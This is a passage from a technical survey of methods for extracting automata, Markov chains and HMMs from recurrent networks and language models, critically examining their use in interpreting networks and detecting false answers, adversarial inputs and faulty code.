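The search found 25.net, an "address" with no @ sign, in 1.6 seconds. When Weiss and colleagues answered the equivalence queries with random strings instead, they found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied. In the digits task, L* produced the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds, and an analyst who only wanted to confirm that the network had learned the task might have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

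The final automata differ greatly in quality. The one for the digits task matched the network on all its training strings and on over 99.9% of random samples, but its 118 states make it hard to read. The one for email addresses was little better than guessing, even on the training strings.

No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth of nesting. For networks trained on this language, L* added one more level to its automaton with each new counterexample. In 400 seconds the method reached depth 8, while random sampling reached depth 2 on one network and depth 3 on another. The method also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepts, even though that network classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

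This answers part of Kolen's objection. A badly placed grid boundary can create or remove states in the final automaton. In L*, the partition only determines which strings the search tries, and a state stays separate only if the network classified specific strings differently. Those classifications, such as the network's acceptance of aca11, don't depend on the partition.

Kolen's point about the choice of machine still stands, because L* can only construct finite automata. For balanced parentheses it produces a series of larger and larger automata, and it would presumably do the same for a chaotic network.

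The method can also miss states. It stops when two approximations of the network agree, and Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that either matches the network. For one of their networks, trained on a five-state language, the method accepted a two-state automaton. This lowered the average accuracy for that group of three networks to about 93%, while most other groups were above 99%.

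### Merging states instead of splitting them

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid equivalence queries altogether. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree that has one state for every beginning of every string, marked with the network's decision to accept or reject it. They then merge two states if the marks are the same and the network's vectors point in nearly the same direction:

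$$\cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 - \kappa, \qquad \kappa = 0.01.$$

For example, the tree for the string ab has one state each for the empty string, a and ab. Suppose the network accepts the empty string and ab, rejects a, and has almost the same vector after reading either accepted string. Merging the states for those two strings turns the path into a loop, so the automaton also accepts abab and ababab, which were not in the sample.

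With 300 strings, this recovered six of the seven Tomita languages every time. On the seventh, where k-means was close to chance, the automata averaged 99.6% accuracy, and three of five were exactly right. But the result depends on the threshold $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the method merged so many states for one language that the automaton accepted only the empty string. Kolen's complaint about the researcher's choices therefore applies here too.

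A small $\kappa$ can be justified if the network is saturated, meaning that every activation is close to −1 or 1. In a saturated network of 100 units, two vectors that differ in just one unit have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 merges only vectors that match in every unit.

Longer training made extraction easier. On one Tomita language, a network scored 100% on the development set after both two and 20 passes through the data, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20. On six of the seven languages, the merged automaton also tended to shrink as training continued, even before any final simplification. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that training itself merges redundant states, which van Rossem and Saxe later observed in their parity networks.

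### Questioning a transformer

L* needs only a network that classifies strings, so membership queries work on a transformer without any changes. The difficulty is choosing vectors for the search. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the latest token's vector just before the model turns it into an output. This vector isn't a full state, but that matters less than it would with a grid, because the vectors only guide the search and each counterexample is still checked against the transformer.

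A Moore machine is an automaton that attaches an output to each state. Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times each, with strings of 32 symbols. Extraction returned the intended Moore machine in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in less than a third of a second.

Two of those 19 successes are misleading. None of the transformers had learned the parity task. On strings of 100 symbols, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right 46% of the time over the last ten positions. Yet two of the three extractions returned a perfect parity machine. The three extracted machines agreed with their transformers only about half the time over the last ten positions, because the search had accepted a description that matched the transformer only on short strings.

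Extraction was more informative when the transformers trained only on valid strings. One language contains only strings of ones, so its automaton needs a rejecting state that it enters after reading a zero and never leaves. Valid strings never reach that state. The machines extracted from these transformers lacked it and matched the transformers' predictions on every test string.

An extraction method can also miss faults because of the strings it leaves out. Before 2026, one method for languages with nested brackets asked the network only about strings whose brackets match, and recorded "no" for all others without asking. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, tested this restriction on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. With the restriction, 136 membership queries produced the correct two-rule grammar. When they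 let the algorithm ask about unbalanced strings as well, the transformer accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 tried. This doesn't estimate its overall error rate, because the algorithm chose many of the strings in response to earlier mistakes. The restricted method found the correct grammar because it assumed that the network rejected every unbalanced string, which is close to what Kolen warned about.

Da Silva and Yovine replace the search through internal vectors with random sampling, so their method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. Before accepting its $i$-th hypothesis, the algorithm checks

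$$n_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random samples. The chance that it ever accepts a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of such samples is then at most $\delta$. With both set to 0.05, the first check takes 74 samples. This is a real guarantee, which the comparison of two automata lacks, but it says little about rare faults. If a fault required one particular sequence of 20 symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, about one in a million random strings of that length would reveal it.

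### Why large vocabularies block the method

These experiments used alphabets of 2 to 38 symbols. Language models have vocabularies of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Even small increases in alphabet size slowed extraction in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues. For five-state languages with three symbols, extraction took 12 seconds or less on average, but with five symbols, 10 of 18 runs reached the 30-second limit.

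The L* table grows only in proportion to the vocabulary, because it needs a row for each state followed by each symbol. If the q/r device had 50,000 tokens, and all of them except r behaved like q, the table would have 150,001 rows instead of seven. A fast program could fill it. Finding a counterexample is much harder, because there are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens and only one of them is rr. There are 125 trillion strings of three tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that, in the worst case, a checker that has access only to outputs and must never be wrong has to try a number of inputs proportional to the total. Internal vectors can direct the search, but it still has to try every token from every cell.

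Language models also have too many states for L*. The algorithm does not tolerate noise, so any difference in an answer can create another state, and a language model almost never produces exactly the same probabilities in two different contexts.

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose a weighted automaton, which gives each string a number such as a probability. Their method rewrites the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then fills a table with the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The recurrent network must also restart for each new token, because its running totals depend on that token's query.

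Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, made L*-style learning work on GPT-2 by shrinking the alphabet. A hand-written automaton determined which symbols could come next, and of these they kept only the two most probable. In one case they compared the professions GPT-2 chose from a list of ten after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in". The probabilities in the learned automaton changed considerably depending on whether a setting made GPT-2 read "medicine" as one token or as three. The automaton therefore describes GPT-2 together with the restrictions and this setting, and contains nothing about text the restrictions rule out.

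Other recent methods handle very large alphabets by treating many inputs alike. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata that can read any of infinitely many numbers in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) covers machines that store a few earlier values and compare new ones with them. Its method found a small change to the input that altered the network's classification in 142 of 180 completed runs. Both approaches suit numerical data, where close values such as 0.50 and 0.51 usually mean similar things. Token numbers are only labels, so tokens 9007 and 9008 may have nothing in common.

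*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) avoids the token vocabulary by modelling the steps that language-model agents take. The method builds a small automaton in milliseconds from records of which step directly followed which, then uses it to predict the next step or an upcoming failure. It does not query the model or use its activations.

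## Building a Markov model from recorded hidden states

Extracting an automaton by querying the network requires trying every symbol from every state, which is impractical with a large vocabulary. Building a Markov model avoids this by counting only the transitions that occur while the network runs on ordinary inputs. It therefore also works for speech, where the input at each step is a vector of sound measurements.

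Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, built such a model from DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recurrent network for turning speech into text. They sorted the inputs into groups as well as the states, and estimated separate probabilities for each group of inputs $x$:

$$P_x(s \to s') = \frac{\text{moves from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ on } x}{\text{all moves out of } s \text{ on } x}$$

For the q/r device, a plain Markov chain records only that one of the three moves from state 1 in the earlier trace for qrqqrqrq leads to state 2. Counting the moves by symbol shows that r causes the change, since both moves on q stay in state 1 and the only move on r leads to state 2.

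A year later, *DeepStellar*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, left out the inputs and used an ordinary Markov chain. Song and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2023.

### Recording and compressing the vectors

Recording hidden states produces a lot of data. Du and colleagues ran DeepSpeech on a fifth of its training recordings and collected about 44 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or about 90 billion numbers in total. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama, the vector for each token has 131,072 numbers, 64 times as many.

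All three projects compress the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If $\bar{s}$ is the average vector and the columns of $W$ are the first $k$ directions, the compressed vector is

$$z = W^\top (s - \bar{s}).$$

The three example states of the q/r device, (0.11, 0.92), (0.13, 0.90) and (0.58, 0.41), lie almost on a straight line, so one principal component describes them nearly perfectly, with values of −0.24, −0.21 and 0.45. The states after q and qq remain close together and far from the state after r.

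### Dividing the space with a grid

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar apply a grid like that of Omlin and Giles to the compressed vectors. If a component's recorded values run from $l$ to $u$, interval $i$ of $m$, counting from zero, is

$$\left[\, l + i\,\frac{u-l}{m},\;\; l + (i+1)\,\frac{u-l}{m} \,\right].$$

If the example uses three intervals, each is 0.23 wide. The first two states fall into the first interval and the third into the last, so the middle interval is empty.

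The number of cells, $m^k$ for $k$ components with $m$ intervals each, again grows quickly. Song and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 10 components with 5, 10 and 15 intervals each, so their grids range from $5^3 = 125$ cells to $15^{10}$, or about $5.8 \times 10^{11}$. (Their results table gives $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ for the largest, apparently by mistake.) One of their datasets, 11,484 texts altered to mislead language models, would give about 1.1 million vectors at 100 tokens per text. Even if each vector fell into a different cell, only about one in 500,000 cells of the largest grid would contain a vector.

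A grid can be too fine even if the analyst stores only the cells that the network visits. In the DeepCruiser experiments, Du and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each of 100 recordings. They measured the overlap between two traces as the number of abstract states that both visit, divided by the number that at least one visits. With three components and ten intervals, more than 5% of the copies had an overlap of 0.9 or more with the original. With 100 intervals, more than 85% had an overlap of 0.1 or less. The researchers concluded that finer grids distinguish inputs better. But they had designed the copies to sound the same to a human listener, so a grid that treats most of them as different may be recording noise.

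The later DeepStellar experiments support this suspicion. Du and colleagues correlated the overlap of two traces with the difference between their transcripts. A useful grid should give a strongly negative correlation, because traces that overlap more should produce more similar transcripts. The table shows some results for the same version of DeepSpeech.

| Components | Intervals | Possible cells | Cells visited | Different transitions | Correlation |
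|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 86 | 755 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 533 | 10,836 | −0.52 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 million | 55,055 | 2,040,096 | −0.62 |
| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 1,108,832 | 21,164,285 | −0.59 |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1 billion | 14,258,035 | 37,594,508 | −0.40 |

The correlation is strongest with a million possible cells and weakens as the grid becomes finer. For an older version of DeepSpeech, it weakened from −0.54 with ten intervals to −0.06 with 40. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the finest grid gave 194,765 states and 213,978 different transitions, an average of 1.1 outgoing transitions per state, so the chain was little more than a list of the recorded traces.

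### Dividing the space with clusters

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a tool for debugging recurrent networks, replaces DeepStellar's grid with clusters for two reasons. The number of grid states grows as $m^k$, and a new vector can fall outside the range of the recorded ones and so have no state. DeepSeer uses 40 clusters, few enough for a person to inspect the diagram.

Whereas k-means uses only the distance to each cluster's centre, a Gaussian mixture also takes the spread of each cluster into account. It describes cluster $j$ as a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu_j$, spread $\Sigma_j$ and share $w_j$ of the data, and gives the probability that a vector $z$ belongs to it as

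$$P(j \mid z) = \frac{w_j\, N(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_l w_l\, N(z;\, \mu_l, \Sigma_l)},$$

where $N$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. Suppose there are two equally common clusters on a line, a narrow one centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a broad one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The value 0.4 is closer to 0, so k-means assigns it to the narrow cluster. But it is four standard deviations from the centre of that cluster and only 1.2 from the centre of the other, so the mixture assigns it to the broad cluster with a probability above 99%.

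Either method assigns every new vector to a cluster, however unusual the vector is. This solves the problem of missing states, but it also removes a sign that the network is doing something new. Song and colleagues restore that sign by counting a vector as unseen if it is further from its cluster's centre than any vector was during training.

### Counting the moves

As in the earlier q/r example, the transition probabilities come from counting. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from state $i$ to state $j$, then

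$$p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

Suppose a network produces the abstract traces AABC, ABBC and AAAB. They contain nine moves:

| From | To A | To B | To C | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | A→A 1/2, A→B 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | B→B 1/3, B→C 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | no recorded move |

For a trace that starts in A, the chain gives AABC a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6. It also allows unrecorded traces, such as ABBBC, because it can combine any recorded moves. Du and colleagues consider this useful generalisation, although some combinations may be impossible for the network.

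Suppose a new text gives the trace AAC. The move from A to C never occurred in the recordings, so the chain gives the trace a probability of zero. The network may be behaving abnormally, or there may just have been too few recordings. If A led to C 10% of the time, the probability that six independent moves out of A would all miss C is $0.9^6$, or 53%. A finer partition leaves fewer recorded moves out of each state, which makes it harder to distinguish a rare move from an impossible one.

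### Recovering lost history

The chain has the same transition probabilities at every visit to B, but the recorded traces suggest that the next state also depends on earlier states. In ABBC, the second B leads to C, yet the chain still gives a third B a probability of 1/3.

The windows that Song and colleagues use with their grids, two or three steps long, are meant to restore some of this history. With windows of two steps, AABC becomes AA, AB, BC, and the three traces together give these probabilities:

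- AA leads to AA with probability 1/3 and to AB with probability 2/3.
- AB leads to BB or BC, with probability 1/2 each.
- BB always leads to BC.

The new chain gives a third B zero probability, but that estimate rests on a single visit to BB. Windows also increase the number of possible states, which leaves even fewer recorded moves for each one. A grid of 125 cells, for example, allows about two million three-step windows.

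A window also cannot recover a difference that the grouping has removed. Suppose the partition merges states 0 and 1 of the q/r device into one state, M. Until the fault appears, the trace contains only M's whether or not the device has read its first r, so a longer window just adds more M's.

An HMM can also recover history, because it adds a layer of hidden states above the abstract ones. Song and colleagues fit HMMs with 100, 200 or 400 hidden states. For the ABC traces, an HMM could have two hidden states that both produce B. The first would lead either to C or to the second B state, which would always lead to C.

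The fitting procedure, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts from a guess at all the probabilities and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current probabilities to estimate which hidden state produced each observation. If a particular B has a 70% chance of coming from the first hidden state and a 30% chance of coming from the second, count it as 0.7 of a visit to one and 0.3 of a visit to the other.
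2. Recalculate the probabilities from these fractional counts:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{expected moves from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{expected moves out of } i}, \qquad e_i(o) = \frac{\text{expected visits to } i \text{ that produce } o}{\text{expected visits to } i}.$$

Here $e_i(o)$ is the probability that hidden state $i$ produces observation $o$. Each round either raises the probability of the recorded traces or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can settle on a suboptimal solution, and the result depends on the initial guess.

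### States that depend on how the network reached them

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) object that DeepStellar's chain does not capture how later states depend on earlier ones. They also group the vectors with k-means, but treat the clusters as symbols and learn the states from the order of the symbols.

Like Merrill and Tsilivis, they first build a tree with one node for every beginning of every trace. Each node $n$ has a count $F(n)$ of the traces that pass through it. In one of their examples, 80 traces begin with a and 50 of these continue with another a, so the probability of that step is 50/80 = 0.625. The algorithm then merges two nodes, $n$ and $n'$, if they end in the same cluster and every continuation $\pi$ has a similar probability after both:

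$$|P(\pi \mid n) - P(\pi \mid n')| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \ln F(n)}{F(n)}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \ln F(n')}{F(n')}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ sets how readily nodes merge. Beyond the first few traces, the permitted difference between two nodes shrinks as their counts grow, so the algorithm keeps them separate only when it has plenty of evidence.

In the ABC traces, a B after a single initial A is always followed by another B, whereas a B after exactly two A's is always followed by C. With enough copies of these traces, the algorithm would give the two B's separate states. A two-step window could not distinguish them, because it would contain AB in both cases.

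The resulting machine is a probabilistic automaton, and its number of states can grow quickly as clusters are added. On short film reviews from IMDB, two clusters gave five states: a starting state, the two clusters and the two possible verdicts. Eight clusters gave 567 states and ten gave 1,505. To limit the size, Dong and colleagues begin with two clusters and add one at a time until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requests.

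### Measuring the model before using it

Song and colleagues assess each extracted model with six measures before they use it. (They add six more to judge the labels that they later attach to the states.)

| Measure | What it calculates | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| State reduction | Abstract states divided by concrete states | A low value |
| Coverage | Unseen states met in testing, divided by the states in the model | A low value |
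| Sensitivity | Share of test vectors that change abstract state after a very small change to the vector | A low value |
| Sink states | How often a state's only exit leads back to itself | No stated target; many may indicate a bias towards certain responses |
| Stationary entropy | How unpredictable the next state is, on average | A value midway between very stable and random |
| Perplexity | How improbable the steps of a text are, on average | A large difference between normal and abnormal texts |

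The three ABC traces contain 12 concrete states in three groups, so the state reduction is 3/12, or 0.25. A model with a single state would do better on this measure and would also have perfect sensitivity, since no vector could change group. But it would explain nothing, so Song and colleagues say reduction has to be balanced against the information that remains.

Coverage has a weakness when the analyst uses a grid. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, a test vector counts as unseen only if it falls outside the range of the whole grid. A vector inside that range doesn't count, even if the training data never reached its cell. In a grid with billions of cells, nearly every cell is empty.

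Stationary entropy requires the share of time $\pi_i$ that the chain spends in each state in the long run:

$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Suppose that C always leads back to A in the ABC chain. In the long run, the chain is then in A for 4/9 of its steps, in B for 3/9 and in C for 2/9. The entropy of the next state is 1 bit after A, 0.92 bits after B and 0 bits after C. Weighted by these fractions, the average is 0.75 bits per step.

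Song and colleagues compare this number with two reference chains. In the stable one, each state leads back to itself 95% of the time, which gives 0.34 bits for three states. In the random one, every move is equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits. Their target is the midpoint, 0.96 bits, which the ABC chain misses by 0.21. They argue that a very predictable chain is too simple to reflect language and that a very random one is unreliable. But they set the target without reference to the network, so an accurate model could miss it. For example, the diagram of the q/r device gives exactly one next state for each symbol, and a device that read only q's would have an entropy of zero. Sink states raise a similar problem, because the diagram correctly includes state 2 of the device, which is a sink.

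For a trace with $N$ steps, perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(\text{step } t \mid \text{earlier steps})}\right)^{1/N}.$$

The perplexity of AABC is $6^{1/3}$, or about 1.8, which is equivalent to a choice among 1.8 equally likely options at each step. The perplexity of AAC is infinite. Song and colleagues score the model by the difference between the perplexities of normal and abnormal texts. Unlike the other five measures, this score requires test texts that have already been sorted into normal and abnormal.

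### What 180 configurations showed

Song and colleagues compared 180 configurations of Markov chains and HMMs, 108 with grids and 72 with clusters. They tested them on Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b in ten combinations of model and task, using more than 6,300 hours of computing time. No configuration was best on all six measures.

| Choice | Better on | Worse on |
|---|---|---|
| More PCA components | Perplexity (9 of 10 combinations), coverage (8 of 10) | Sensitivity, stationary entropy |
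| Clusters instead of a grid | State reduction, coverage | Stationary entropy, in most tasks |
| Markov chain instead of HMM | State reduction, coverage, sink states, perplexity | Stationary entropy |

Gaussian mixtures usually scored between k-means and the grid, and k-means was less sensitive to small changes. The scores are ranks, so they show which setting did better but not by how much.

The grids and clusters were compared under different settings. The clustered models had 200, 400 or 600 states, after PCA had reduced the vectors to between 512 and 2,048 dimensions. The grids had between 125 and $5.8 \times 10^{11}$ possible cells in at most ten dimensions. The better state reduction of the clustered models is therefore largely due to the settings. A fairer test would compare a 600-state grid with 600 clusters in the same ten dimensions.

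Song and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the HMMs to the second layer of states, which moves the model further from the recorded transitions. Lack of data could be another reason, since an HMM with 400 hidden states and 600 possible observations has about 400,000 probabilities to estimate, and one of the coding tasks had only 164 problems.

A separate experiment in the appendix suggests that some of the trade-offs matter little in practice. The researchers varied the number of PCA components from one to the full size of the vector and used each model to detect abnormal behaviour. A single component did worse, but from ten components upwards there was no clear trend. (For Llama2-7b they give the full size as 4,096, the output of one layer, although the main text describes recording all 32.)

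The number of states mattered more. With clusters, detection improved up to about 1,000 states and then declined. With a grid, it also improved at first but then fell to chance, presumably because new texts rarely reached cells that the training data had visited. In the DeepStellar results for speech, too, a grid of intermediate fineness worked best.

Of the six measures, perplexity best predicted how well a model would detect abnormal behaviour. Its correlation with detection performance was between 0.37 and 0.90 in nine of the ten combinations, and close to zero in the tenth. Some correlation is expected, because the perplexity score already measures how far apart normal and abnormal texts are. State reduction and coverage correlated positively with performance in some combinations and negatively in others, so neither is reliable for choosing a model.

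### Agreement with the network's answers

None of the six measures tests whether the chain reproduces the network's outputs, so they cannot show that it "mimics the behavior of original LLMs", as Song and colleagues describe it. Suppose someone ran a language model on a fixed set of texts, then replaced the final component that turns its last vector into token probabilities with a random one. The network would now predict nonsense, but its recorded vectors for those texts would not change, and neither would the extracted chain or its scores for state reduction, coverage, sensitivity, sink states and entropy.

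Fidelity is easy to measure when the network is a classifier. Dong and colleagues define it as the share of test inputs $x$ in a set $T$ on which the extracted automaton $A$ and the network $R$ give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in T \text{ with } A(x) = R(x)}{|T|}$$

On two sets of film reviews, the probabilistic automata agreed with the networks 89% and 96% of the time on average. An older method, which also clusters the vectors but keeps only the most frequent transitions, reached 64% and 62%. The L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues didn't finish within 400 seconds on either set, whose vocabularies contain 20,995 and 388,441 words. On artificial languages with small alphabets, its automata agreed with the networks more often than the probabilistic automata did, by about three percentage points.

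The probabilistic automata have an advantage in this comparison. To classify a review, Dong and colleagues first run the network on it and give the automaton the resulting sequence of clusters, whereas an automaton learned with L* receives only the text. A recurrent classifier computes its answer from its last vector, so the last cluster may already reveal most of the answer. The comparison doesn't show how much the earlier clusters add.

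The 40-state models in DeepSeer matched their networks' predictions on 99%, 97% and 85% of the test data in three text-classification tasks. High agreement can partly reflect how often a network gives its most common answer, since about 92% of the comments in one task's training data had the same label.

To run a comparable test on a language model, an analyst would record which tokens tend to follow each abstract state, then compare these predictions with the network's own on new texts. A chain with 600 states could make at most 600 different predictions, but a transformer gives slightly different probabilities after almost every text, so the analyst would have to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement.

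## Labelling the states and using them to detect faults

State labelling shows an analyst which states in a chain of 600 numbered clusters go with false answers or harmful requests. The analyst starts with texts that already have a score for the property being studied, such as 1 for a truthful answer and 0 for a false one. Each visit to a state gets the score of the text in which it occurs, and the state's label is the average score over all its visits.

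Suppose that the ABC trace AAAB comes from a truthful answer, and AABC and ABBC come from false ones:

| State | Visits in the truthful answer | All visits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Song and colleagues score a new answer by averaging the labels along its trace. For example, the trace ABC scores (0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.25. The original trace for the truthful answer, AAAB, scores 0.44, higher than the other two original traces, AABC (0.31) and ABBC (0.25).

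The labels are crude because every word in a false answer gets that answer's score, even harmless words like "the". With enough answers, states that occur equally often in truthful and false answers should have labels close to the overall average, here 1/3, so that the other states stand out. An answer also counts for more in a state's label the longer it stays in that state. A has a label of 0.5, although only one of the three answers is truthful, because that answer stays in A for three steps.

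Labelled states can suggest where an answer went wrong. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model is asked whether water vapour or air is denser and gives the wrong answer, water vapour. The trace enters a state labelled 0.01 at the word "denser", and the whole answer scores 0.04.

The average does not depend on the order of the states, so CBA would score 0.25, the same as ABC. The score does not use the transition probabilities. Order matters only if each abstract state is a window of successive vectors, as in some of the grids.

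### Scoring the moves

Song and colleagues do use transition probabilities when they look for unusual inputs, such as sentences in Shakespearean style or sentences altered to mislead the model. They label each transition with its probability and score a text by averaging the probabilities of its transitions. AABC scores (1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56, while AAC scores (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25 because its transition from A to C was never recorded. In their illustration, an ordinary sentence scores 0.78 and its Shakespearean version 0.34.

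This method doesn't need examples of abnormal text, and its score stays finite after a single new move, whereas perplexity becomes infinite. But normal moves can also be improbable. If normal texts leave a state in ten equally common ways, each of those moves has a probability of only 0.1, so a normal text gets a worse score for passing through that state.

### Early detection results

The table gives results for the 180 configurations of Markov chains and HMMs from the previous section. For each configuration, Song and colleagues tested whether transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases. The AUROC columns cover only the configurations with a significant difference.

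| Task | Model | Configurations that passed | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
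| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bad code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bad code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

About 5% of configurations would pass by chance, so the extracted models do contain some information about abnormal behaviour. But a configuration can pass the test and still be a poor detector, because with many recorded moves even a slight difference is statistically significant. In the unusual-style task on Alpaca-7b, a randomly chosen configuration had a p-value of about $10^{-15}$, yet the mean AUROC was only 0.55.

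The best scores overstate performance on new data, because each is the highest of up to 180 attempts. HumanEval, which has the highest score, contains only 164 programming problems, so luck could explain some of the gap between its mean of 0.69 and its best result of 0.90.

The top five configurations in every task were all Markov chains. On TruthfulQA with Alpaca-7b, a grid of 125 cells in three dimensions and a set of 600 clusters in 1,024 dimensions both scored 0.71. For that task, a very coarse description apparently contained most of the information the method could use.

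Song and colleagues also propose six measures for judging the labels. One of them, preciseness, is how closely the labels match the true scores. Its correlation with AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00, which is unsurprising because the detector relies on accurate labels. The other five measures had mixed correlations with AUROC.

The researchers suggest choosing a configuration using the measures that correlate best with AUROC. For all four coding tasks, this recipe picked a configuration with the highest AUROC. But they had chosen the measures using the same results, so the recipe still needs to be tested on tasks not used to design it. They also did not run a probe on the coding tasks, so it is unclear whether the abstract states helped at all.

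### One model for true answers and another for false ones

An analyst can also build a separate model for each kind of text and ask which one fits a new trace better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, do this in PoLLMgraph, the detector of false statements mentioned earlier. Let $o_t$ be the abstract state at step $t$, and let $y$ be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a truthful one. Their Markov version computes

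$$P(o_{1:n}, y) = P(y)\,P(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n} P(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y).$$

In the ABC example, the truthful chain comes from AAAB alone, so A leads to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. In the false chain, these probabilities are reversed. Every trace starts in A, so a new trace AAAAB has a probability of $(2/3)^3 \times 1/3 = 8/81$ under the truthful chain and $(1/3)^3 \times 2/3 = 2/81$ under the false one. Only one of the three original answers was truthful, so the truthful chain's probability gets half the weight of the false chain's, and the probability that the new answer is truthful is 2/3. This score does depend on the order of the states, since the false chain gives ABC a probability of 4/9 but gives ACB zero.

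The other version of PoLLMgraph uses an HMM. Zhu and colleagues fit it to all the traces with the Baum–Welch algorithm, then find the most probable sequence of hidden states behind each trace. By counting how often each hidden state occurs in true and false answers, they obtain $P(s \mid y)$, the probability of hidden state $s$ for each kind of answer. The score of a new trace adds up the probabilities of all the hidden paths that could have produced it:

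$$P(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \sum_{s_{0:n}} P(y)\,P(s_0 \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, y)\,P(o_t \mid s_t, y).$$

In this form the order of states matters, because the probability of each hidden state depends on the one before it.

### How the order drops out

To make predictions, Zhu and colleagues simplify the formula. They replace $P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, y)$ with $P(s_t \mid y)$, which removes the link between successive hidden states, and $P(o_t \mid s_t, y)$ with $P(o_t \mid s_t)$. Each factor in the product now involves the hidden state of just one step, so the sum over paths splits into a separate sum for each step:

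$$P(y)\sum_{s_{0:n}} P(s_0 \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid y)\,P(o_t \mid s_t) = P(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_y(o_t),$$

$$\text{where } q_y(o) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid y)\,P(o \mid s).$$

The sum over $s_0$ disappears because its probabilities add up to 1, leaving a product of one number per step. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so any two traces with the same states in a different order get the same score.

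A small example shows the split. Suppose there are two hidden states. The first produces A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the second produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. In false answers, the hidden states have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The trace AB has four possible hidden paths, with probabilities of 0.16, 0.072, 0.008 and 0.0036, which add up to 0.2436. Working one step at a time gives

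$$q_1(A) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42, \qquad q_1(B) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58,$$

and 0.42 × 0.58 is also 0.2436. The trace BA has the same probability.

Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum of fixed weights:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid o_{1:n})}{P(y=0 \mid o_{1:n})} = \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{q_1(o_t)}{q_0(o_t)}.$$

PoLLMgraph has 250 abstract states by default, so its HMM detector is equivalent to 250 weights and a constant. This is very close to state labelling. Each state has a fixed weight, and the detector adds these weights along the trace instead of averaging them.

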